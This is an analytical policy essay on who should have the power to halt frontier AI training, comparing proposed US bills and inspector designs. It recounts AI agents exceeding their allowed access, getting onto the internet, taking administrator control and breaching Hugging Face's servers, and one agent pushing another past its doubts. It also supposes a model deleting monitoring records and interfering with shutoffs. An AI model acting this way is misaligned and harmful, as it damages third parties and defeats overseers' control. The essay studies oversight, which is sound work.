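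The bigger obstacle to using this bill against a training run is that it concerns deployed systems. The Secretary could order a company to stop inference (running a model to produce outputs), cut off users, suspend accounts or shut the system down. Stopping inference might also halt reinforcement learning, because a model has to produce outputs to attempt its tasks. But the bill covers companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A literal reading excludes a model still in training, which has no customers and has earned nothing, though the department could revise these definitions by rule.

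A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order would lapse if the Secretary of Commerce ran out of time. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, which would protect both the evidence and the company's investment.

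| | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials in named offices | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What must be shown | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm | An incident has already occurred |
| Covers training | Yes, perhaps not early in a run | Yes | Not expressly |
| First time limit | 45 days | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | None stated |
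| Ordinary court review | Only after a final order | Needed to keep the order in force | On petition within 60 days |

A fourth plan would let a judge decide. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and the news outlet Politico obtained a copy. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report imminent risks within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act. Commerce could then ask a federal court to block the model, but only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The danger would also have to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous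 models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds. The draft follows the general pattern of workplace safety law, in which an inspector reports a danger, the department asks a court for an order and the court decides whether to grant it.

### Where the bills stand

None of these powers exists yet. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, and it was still only a proposal at the start of November. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing in August for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted the bill to include new language on containing models.

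Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 26 November 2026).

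Both bills will soon expire, when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will control both chambers in January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form their AI legislation will take. The details of section 8 could change a good deal before anything like it becomes law.

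### Evaluators who only report

The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2026 for placing outside evaluators permanently inside the labs and giving them a direct line to the government. They would read internal messages and logs, talk to executives and investigate incidents. Leicht says their remit would include "a red button", by which he means a call to someone in government who could intervene if a developer seemed about to lose control of its models. The evaluators would have little authority of their own, and the government would have to make a separate decision each time it wanted something done.

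Leicht gives several reasons for stationing outside evaluators, rather than government officials, at AI developers. The government lacks enough people with the right expertise, and nobody knows which department will end up in charge of AI, so a team built by one department might be sidelined when another took over. Outside evaluators could work for whichever department ended up in charge, and they already know the labs' staff and customs. Leicht expects that staff would stop talking in an internal chat channel if government officials joined it. Leicht also thinks government staff should not have such deep access to private companies, and compares the practice to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms. Separating the people with access from the people with power is meant to limit the government's control over a company's daily work.

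The most useful point here is that engineers may talk less openly to an inspector who can halt their run. An inspector without that power might therefore learn more, and a senior official acting on the inspector's report could make better decisions than an inspector with the power to halt a run could make alone. But engineers would soon work out that the inspector's call to that official could also stop their run. The advantage probably depends on how often such calls led to orders, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

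Unlike the bills, the first version of Leicht's plan would rely on the White House telephoning companies and expecting them to comply. Leicht would prefer legislation and suggests basing it on the FRONTIER Act, but doubts that Congress will act in time. Leicht concedes that relying on phone calls is probably not quite constitutional and would concentrate power in an objectionable way. It would also lose most of the advantages of leaving the decision to agency leadership. The White House would not have to put its findings in writing, the order would have no expiry date, and a company afraid to offend the administration would be unlikely to challenge it in court. Leicht would have the government oversee evaluators, because they can grow too close to the companies that host them.

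OpenAI's blueprint separates evaluation from decision even more sharply. Under it, CAISI would test each model before release but could not block the release. Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's June proposal, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Both plans focus on releases, so neither settles who should halt a training run. OpenAI's principle that representative government should decide is a good argument against leaving the decision to a company or a private evaluator. But somebody in government needs the power to act on the evaluator's findings, and Khan adds that officials need enough expertise of their own to do more than ratify what the companies propose.

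### What nuclear and bank inspectors can order

The United States already stations inspectors permanently inside private companies without giving them the power to halt operations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and its rules give them the same immediate access as the plant's regular employees. They can watch operators at work, read records and raise problems with the plant's managers and their own superiors, but they cannot order a reactor to shut down. That order comes from the commission, or from senior officials to whom it has delegated the power. It can take effect immediately if public safety requires it, and the company can then argue at a hearing that the order rests on suspicion rather than adequate evidence.

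Resident nuclear inspectors are probably the closest existing match for inspectors embedded at AI developers, and they are evidence that an industry can have permanent inspection without giving the inspector the power to order a stop. But a nuclear inspector rarely needs that power. Each reactor's licence contains detailed operating limits, and if the plant breaches one and cannot fix the problem in the time allowed, its operators must shut the reactor down themselves. The inspector only has to notice that the limit applies. AI developers have no comparable binding limits for training. ARI's requirement to write stopping conditions into each developer's framework would be a start, but until those conditions are precise enough to settle most cases, the reactor comparison gives less support to a rule that inspectors may only report.

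Bank supervision divides powers between examiners and their agency in a similar way. Examiners assigned to the largest banks can demand records, question staff and identify faults that management must correct. Banks usually comply, partly because they know what may follow if they do not. The agency issues the binding order to stop an unsafe practice. Normally it must first bring charges and offer a hearing, but if the practice could make the bank insolvent or seriously weaken it before that process ends, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the order aside. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order is similar but does not allow this early access to a court.

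ARI models its standing oversight team on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, and having examiners report while senior officials give the order is consistent with that model. Bank examiners can have considerable influence without formal power to stop anything, as long as the bank expects the agency to back them up. A new AI agency would have to earn that expectation, and companies might reasonably ignore an inspector's warnings until they had seen a Secretary act on one.

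## The case for splitting the power between inspector and agency

The law need not give the same person the power to pause a training run overnight and the power to halt it for three months. An overnight pause needs someone who is on site and understands the logs. A three-month halt affects competition and national policy, so a senior official has a better claim to decide it. If an inspector pauses a run only because the model seems to be behaving oddly, somebody else should check that judgement before the pause lasts long. There is much less to check if the model has done something that the developer agreed in advance would stop the run.

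Neither House bill would let an inspector stop a run, even briefly. The four designs below are therefore sketches, and the hours in them are only examples.

### Four ways to divide the power

The simplest arrangement lets one inspector order a short hold in writing. The developer pauses the run, and the inspector sends the evidence to the agency, whose leadership then has, say, 24 hours to confirm, narrow or lift the order. If leadership does nothing, the order lapses and the developer may resume. ARI's emergency order applies the same approach between the government and a court, lapsing after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. An inspector should need fairly little evidence to begin a hold, because a mistaken one leaves the developer's chips idle for only about a day. But an agency that is slow or would rather not decide can end any hold by ignoring it.

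A legislature that did not trust one person with this power could require two signatures. The inspector who notices the problem calls a colleague, who must check the same logs and question the engineers separately before signing. The run continues until both have signed. If the colleague disagrees or does not answer, the first inspector can only report the problem. In return, the hold could last longer before leadership had to confirm it, perhaps 72 hours. Requiring a second signature should prevent some false stops, but some necessary stops will be missed. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by contrast, either of two inspectors can block a run before it starts.

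Another possibility is to let the inspector halt a run only under conditions written before it begins. The developer and the agency agree on a list of events, such as the model reaching the internet from a closed practice environment. When the inspector has evidence that one of them has happened, the developer must pause the run. An appeal then considers only whether the event happened, not how dangerous it was. Because the reason for the pause is clear, it need not expire automatically and could last until the developer shows that it has corrected the fault. The inspector can report other concerns but cannot halt the run over them.

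A statute could require the developer to pause whenever the inspector objects in writing, and to stay paused until the agency rules, without the inspector having to give an order. ARI's suggestion that developers halt while people dispute a safeguard comes close to this, but its one-sentence example does not specify who may raise a dispute or who settles it. Under this rule the run would stay paused if the agency's leadership did nothing, whereas after a short hold it would resume. The two House bills differ in the same way over what happens when a Secretary fails to decide in time.

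A duty to pause gives the developer a strong reason to press the agency for an answer. It also lets the agency stop a run indefinitely by never ruling, without having to defend the decision. The law would need to set a deadline for the ruling, after which the developer could go to court.

### What developers have promised about halting

Written conditions would be easier to introduce if developers had already published usable ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies and lists eight with conditions for halting development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies commit to stopping if a worrying capability emerges before they have adequate protections against it.

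Meta made one of the plainest promises to stop development. It said it would stop if it judged that a model had reached its critical risk threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. To apply this, an inspector would have to decide whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, and then whether any safeguard could prevent it. Two competent inspectors could easily disagree on both questions.

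OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a similar difficulty. A model that reaches a "Critical" capability during development needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, though the definition doesn't specify how many. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

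This condition was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The Astra finding and the attack on Hugging Face both contributed to these pauses. A developer will therefore sometimes halt training on a vague condition. But OpenAI decided for itself whether the condition might be met, which work to stop and when to resume. An inspector relying only on the framework's wording would have struggled to force any of those decisions.

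The same announcement contains a much more usable rule. OpenAI's monitoring system sends its highest-priority alert when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the required pause as immediate. OpenAI went further in November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

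An outsider could apply these rules from the records alone, by checking whether an alert went out and whether anyone showed within half an hour that it was false. A capability threshold, by contrast, requires a forecast of what people could do with the model. The 30-minute rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But it is a company procedure, so OpenAI can change it whenever it likes.

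OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, suggests another condition. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An inspector could easily check that the documentation existed, but would find it much harder to judge whether its argument was good enough.

The broader promises have weakened even as these working rules have become more precise. AiNews reported that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

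Anthropic has changed its policy more. The original 2023 version committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of those protections, a security standard, to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and by insiders whom a foreign state had compromised. This made the standard easier to meet and a pause less likely. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment altogether, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains. Its main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

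People disagree about how much the rewrite removed. The old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors were not matching them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast". Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

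The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay development under either of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. An inspector inside Anthropic could not apply either condition, because both depend on what is happening inside other companies.

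The definition of "highly capable" would also be hard to apply. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is close to that doubling, but it does not establish the cause or whether progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, and admits that it cannot yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision, though in some cases the board and an oversight trust must also approve.

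Anthropic gave a second reason for the change, and this reason matters for any law based on written conditions. Crossing a threshold could trigger costly protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. An inspector with the power to apply the condition could make that declaration instead. But a company that writes its own conditions can still make them vague. ARI therefore proposes that the government set minimum standards for these frameworks, with thresholds based on model behaviour or test results and safety margins that cannot later be reduced. Binding every large American developer to these standards would also address much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, though it would not bind competitors abroad.

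### A Friday night

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning is practising programming tasks in a closed environment. At 22:00 on a Friday the inspector notices that the monitoring records for several hundred tasks are missing. By 22:20 the cluster's logs have shown that the model has been deleting the records before the monitor could read them. The engineer on duty thinks this is harmless, because deleting files frees disk space and so speeds up the tests, and the model has probably just learned that faster tests score better. The engineer wants to leave the run going and fix the logging on Monday. That explanation may well be right, but a model that was learning to hide its behaviour might look the same at this stage, and nobody can see what it did in the missing tasks.

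With a 24-hour short hold, the inspector signs at 22:30 on Friday and the run stops at 22:40, once the engineers have saved a checkpoint. The agency's duty officer has the evidence by 23:00. On Saturday morning, agency technicians give a copy of the checkpoint new tasks in which deleting records doesn't make the work faster. If the model stops deleting them, the engineer was probably right, and the agency's leadership can lift the hold by mid-afternoon. If the model keeps deleting them, leadership has until 22:30 to confirm the hold. This works only if somebody with the authority to sign is available on Saturday, because a 24-hour hold that begins on a Friday night includes no working hours. The law could require a deputy to be on call, or let the hold last until noon on the next working day, here 61.5 hours.

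If the hold needs two inspectors, the first calls a colleague at 22:30. The colleague logs in from home, reads the records, speaks to the engineer and signs at 23:50, and the run stops at midnight. The model has worked for another 80 minutes with its monitoring broken. If the colleague does not answer until eight the next morning, the model works that way all night. If the colleague accepts the engineer's explanation, the run continues through the weekend unless agency leadership intervenes.

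When the inspector must rely on a written condition, the result depends on its wording. Suppose the list includes "the model disables or alters a monitoring system". The inspector can then sign at 22:30 despite the engineer's explanation, because the condition does not depend on the model's reasons. On Saturday the engineers move the records somewhere the model cannot reach. At 18:00 they show the inspector that the monitoring works again, and the run resumes without a ruling from the agency. If the condition is instead an alert from the monitoring system, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, there might be no alert, because the model has deleted the records the monitor needed. The inspector would then know about the tampering but have no power to stop the run.

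Under a duty to pause on objection, the inspector objects at 22:30 on Friday and the developer pauses the run at 22:40. The engineers repair the logging on Saturday and ask the inspector to withdraw the objection. If the inspector refuses until somebody has tested whether the model will tamper with its monitoring in other ways, the company will probably spend Sunday telephoning the agency. The agency's technicians start work at 09:00 on Monday and its leaders rule at 17:00, when the run has been idle for more than 66 hours.

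The designs differ most if the agency never answers. The table assumes that the second inspector signs at 23:50, the written condition covers tampering, and the developer repairs nothing.

| | Short hold | Two inspectors | Written condition | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 22:40 | Paused | Running | Paused | Paused |
| Saturday 00:00 | Paused | Paused | Paused | Paused |
| Saturday 22:30 | Resumes | Paused | Paused | Paused |
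| Tuesday 00:00 | Running | Resumes | Paused until repaired | Paused until the agency rules |

When either of the first two holds lapses, training resumes with the model's monitoring still broken. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the developer to repair any fault it does not dispute before restarting the run.

### Habitual approval, repeated holds and surprises

Agency leadership might confirm every hold out of habit. An official with a few hours to review a technical file may well sign it rather than risk being the person who let a dangerous run continue. The inspector would then control long stops as well as short ones in practice. Some automatic confirmation seems unavoidable while agencies have few people who understand training runs. The law could reduce it by requiring technicians who work separately from the inspector to test the checkpoint, and by requiring the official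 to give written reasons. It could also limit each confirmation to a week or so, after which a court would have to approve any extension. If officials confirmed most holds, their written reasons would help show whether they were signing without reading or inspectors were choosing their cases well.

An inspector could also turn a short hold into a long one by issuing another as soon as the first lapsed. Forbidding a second hold on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for the Secretary's provisional orders, would not reliably prevent this, because a large run produces odd behaviour all the time and a determined inspector could usually find a new fact. A limit on total time would be harder to evade. If unconfirmed holds could take up no more than 48 hours in any 30 days, an inspector acting alone could halt training for at most about 7% of the time. But an inspector who had used up the 48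 hours on false alarms could not stop a real danger later in the month without going to leadership.

The most serious problem with written conditions is that they cover only the dangers somebody thought of. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a condition that depended on a monitoring alert would not have helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, partly because they too might miss emerging risks and partly because they might be too cautious.

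A general condition such as "any other serious danger" would cover the gap, but it would bring back the open-ended judgement that written conditions are meant to avoid. Combining two of the designs would be better. An event on the list would pause the run until the developer corrected the fault. For anything else, the inspector could order only a short hold, which would lapse unless the agency's leadership confirmed it. The agency could then add newly discovered dangers to the list. When the inspector and the developer disagreed about whether an event was on the list, the run would pause either way, and they could argue during the pause about how long it should last.

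## How fast danger develops and how fast each chain can act

An inspector's short hold might stop a run a day or more before an order from agency leadership could. Whether that matters depends on how fast the danger develops and whether halting the run would stop it. Some of the fastest dangers come from copies of a model that are not in training.

### Dangers that arise before release

A model that gets out of its test environment can do some harm within minutes, for instance by posting a stolen password where anyone can read it. A serious attack on another company is likely to take days, because most of what the model tries will fail. Halting the training run stops a model that is acting as part of its training, but not a saved checkpoint that engineers are testing or using for their own work.

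A thief can copy a model's weights in an afternoon. If the weights fill two terabytes and the thief's connection carries one gigabit per second, copying them takes about four and a half hours, or under half an hour on a connection ten times as fast. Breaking in may take much longer, so there may be some warning before the copying starts. But halting the run does very little about theft, because the checkpoints already saved are still on the company's disks. It only keeps the thief from getting later, better ones. To stop the theft, the company needs to cut the connection, change its keys and move the weights somewhere safer. The exception is when the model is copying its own weights, which a halt would stop.

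The slowest of these dangers, and so the one that leaves the most time to decide, comes from AI agents that do research with little supervision. An agent is a copy of a model that works through long tasks using tools such as a code editor. A developer may let agents write training code, run experiments and judge the results while its staff read only a sample of the work. A fault could then build up unnoticed over weeks or months, for instance if the agents learn to cheat on experiments or tamper with the training of the next model. Halting the run does the most good against this danger because it keeps the fault from getting deeper into the model in training, although the agents can continue working elsewhere in the company.

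### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. This happened while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, not while it was training them. The test ran in a closed environment, with some of the models' usual safeguards removed. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were looking for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

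The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one of them left a note in a shared software service asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to get internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. An internal team noticed some of this around that time.

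On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were passing messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. The agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July. The next day responders took it offline and rebuilt it after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

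Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They first extracted secret credentials from Hugging Face's servers about 76.5 hours later, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, which was 21:38 on Friday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Over the weekend they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July, which includes two days of preparation before the first breach. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed.

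Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine activity, flagged it, and staff shut the attackers out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous attacker, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

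OpenAI's own alert, about odd activity on its internal network, came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than eight days after the first breach. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI did not stop all training of the research model until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.

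### Whether an inspector could have stopped it sooner

An order given between 8 and 11 July would have prevented the break-in, but an inspector would probably have known nothing at that point, because OpenAI was not monitoring these evaluations for misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind, and a new attack may look different.

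The alert on 27 June offered a better chance, with two weeks to spare. But an inspector would have had to overrule the on-call staff while knowing little more than they did. The test was supposed to involve hacking, which probably made hacking look normal. OpenAI now says that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner, although that is easier to see afterwards.

An inspector would have had the best chance of helping at the restart on 7 July. The service had just failed, responders knew that agents had taken control of it, and the evaluations had already stopped. An inspector who had heard about the messages in May or June could have told the people leading the response and refused to let the tests resume until somebody had explained the messages. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A 24-hour short hold could have prevented the attack if someone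 had used it to find out what the agents were doing, but it might have achieved nothing if everyone had spent it repairing the service. We can't know whether an inspector would have connected the messages to the takeover. Outsiders investigated the agents' behaviour only later, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

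By 19 July it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but an inspector on call might still have shortened the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. During that time agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

In July, an order to halt only the training run would not have stopped the evaluation. An order in late May would have done more, because the agents were still in training and it was making their behaviour worse. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of the runs that produced the research model. Some of these attempts earned the agents a good score, which made them more likely to try again.

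In May or June, the obstacle was the level of danger that the law would require rather than speed, since even a slow agency could have acted within six weeks. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and few people would have described some notes between agents that way. A short hold that needed less evidence could have allowed time to investigate.

### An inspector's order and a referral to the Secretary

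Let W be the time between a usable warning and the harm. Let a be the time an inspector needs to stop the work, and b the time an agency needs, counting from the same warning. The inspector's power prevents harm that the agency could not prevent only if

a < W < b

If W is shorter than a, both are too late, and if W is longer than b, either will do.

An inspector who is awake, has access to the logs and needs nobody's approval might take an hour to act. But the breach came on a Friday night in San Francisco, and the alert on 19 July came just after five on a Sunday morning. An inspector who works 40 of the week's 168 hours is absent about three quarters of the time. Covering every hour would take at least five people, allowing for holidays.

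Under the FRONTIER Act, the agency's time includes up to 72 hours for the assessor to make a referral, plus however long the Secretary of Commerce then takes to decide. The U.S. House bill starts the 72 hours at the assessor's determination, so any investigation before that adds to the total. But a conscientious assessor might telephone within the hour.

The table compares the two chains using invented but plausible figures. The inspector takes one hour. In the other chain, the assessor reaches a determination at once and refers it to the Secretary after either one hour or the full 72, and the Secretary then takes another 12 hours.

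| Warning before the harm | Inspector's order | Referral after 1 hour | Referral after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 6 hours | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 24 hours | In time | In time | Too late |
| 76 hours | In time | In time | Too late |
| 2 weeks | In time | In time | In time |

The inspector can therefore act about half a day sooner than a prompt agency and about three and a half days sooner than a slow one. The 76-hour row is close to the July case. If an assessor had spotted the agents on the internet at once and used the full 72 hours, the referral would have reached Washington at 20:06 on a Friday. The Secretary would have had four and a half hours to read it, decide and serve an order before the breach.

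Some of the delay would be easy to remove. Congress could cut the 72 hours to six and require the Secretary to keep a deputy on call. A provisional order binds the company on receipt, but it must include a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary would have to specify that compliance be immediate. Any order, including an inspector's, also takes time to carry out. OpenAI needed ten days after its alert to find the last running checkpoint in the model's family, even though it was searching its own computers.

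Leadership can also act very quickly once persuaded, as in June 2026, when the government gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the government had learned of a way past one model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found. The 90 minutes began only after officials had heard about the problem, understood it and agreed on what to do. An inspector would save time on those earlier steps.

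The AI Kill Switch Act could well be slower than the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult two other officials and wait for an incident to occur. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the sponsor cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill. But that attack began in a structured test, so the bill's exception for structured testing, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also notes, might apply. The department could argue that the test ended when the models broke into somebody else's servers, but it would lose time making that argument.

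### Automatic shutoffs and the developer's own staff

One argument that both chains are too slow is the pace of the attack itself. On 11 July, the agents placed their prepared file on Hugging Face and were reading its secret credentials three minutes later. Twenty-six minutes after that, they had shared the credentials with other agents. At another point, an agent hesitated because it doubted that the attack was authorised. A second agent told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. No inspector could read the logs, question an engineer and sign an order in that time.

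Both companies have since tried to respond faster. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying behaviour. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the two steps can take up to an hour, about as long as an inspector would need. OpenAI is also building a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert, and ultimately wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision, as internet access during training now does.

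Staff sometimes stop a model without being told to. OpenAI described a separate case on 20 July in which it paused a pre-release model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Staff know the systems and can act without first explaining themselves to an outsider.

The objection is right about single steps, and a developer should have automatic shutoffs for them. It is less convincing about whole attacks. This one took thousands of actions over several days, and stopping the agents at any time in the 76 hours before the breach would have spared Hugging Face. OpenAI failed to stop them mainly because of its staff's decisions, not their speed. Staff looked at the alert in June and let the evaluation continue, then restarted it in July without understanding what the agents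 had been doing.

Automatic shutoffs also work only where somebody has installed them. According to OpenAI's later tests, its monitoring was already good enough to catch behaviour of this kind, but it covered other work. A capable model might also interfere with the shutoff. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although there is no sign that they used them to disable it. On the same day, agents running on a different model found stolen key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. Shutting down only the original model would not have prevented this.

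A shutoff needs a rule for telling an attack from permitted work, which is hard during a hacking test because the permitted work is itself hacking. If the rule is too sensitive, the system will stop harmless jobs every day and engineers will get used to restarting them. An inspector could test whether the shutoffs work, check which jobs they cover, and read the explanation before a job restarts. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, with fines of up to $2 million a day if they don't. It would be more useful here if it clearly applied to models in training and internal testing.

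### Where the inspector's day or two matters

An inspector's power to halt training does little to stop the theft of model weights. If the copying takes half an hour, only the security staff or an automatic limit on outgoing data can interrupt it. If there are days of warning, the useful order is to lock down the weights. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the research model's family by 23 July, four days after its alert. An inspector could reasonably have demanded that on the first day, but would have lacked the power to order it under a law that allowed only a halt to the run.

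For research agents whose faults build up over three months, the inspector's largest advantage in the table, about three and a half days, is roughly 4% of the time available. Agency leadership usually has time to deliberate longer and decide better. But the FRONTIER Act's ordinary procedure is much slower than its emergency one. When an assessor decides that a developer's safeguards are no longer adequate, the assessor has seven days to send a supplemental report to the department and the developer. The developer then has 21 days to send the department its response, with the assessor's opinion of it. The two deadlines add up to 28 days, nearly a third of the three months. At a company whose models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic's are, twice as much can change in that time. Shorter deadlines would fix most of this without giving anyone on site the power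 to halt a run.

An inspector's authority to halt work is most useful when a model is acting where it should not and the harm is still hours or a few days away. Even then, the order has to cover evaluations and other internal use, someone has to be on call at night, and the monitors have to be running. The authority is also useful after an automatic shutoff or a pause by the developer's staff, because someone then has to decide whether the work may resume. Engineers who want their results will be inclined to restart once the immediate fault is fixed, as OpenAI's were on 7 July. An inspector would not have to act within minutes in these cases, and could keep the work stopped for another day or two while agency leadership finds out whether anything else was wrong.

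## What a pause costs, and how likely harm must be to justify it

Keeping a run stopped for another day or two makes sense only if the harm this might prevent outweighs the cost. A pause costs the developer money because its chips sit idle, it may lose the work done since the last checkpoint, its engineers have to restart the run, and its product comes out later. The lost work and the restart cost little. Idle chips cost millions of dollars a day, and the later release could easily cost as much again.

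### Idle chips, lost work and restarting

The largest training clusters have grown to about 100,000 chips. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets chips exchange data during training, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the companies racing to build larger ones. An hour on an Nvidia H100, an older chip that developers still use for training, cost $2.74 in mid-October, according to the transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each. Leaving them idle would cost $6 million a day, or $270 million over the full 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last.

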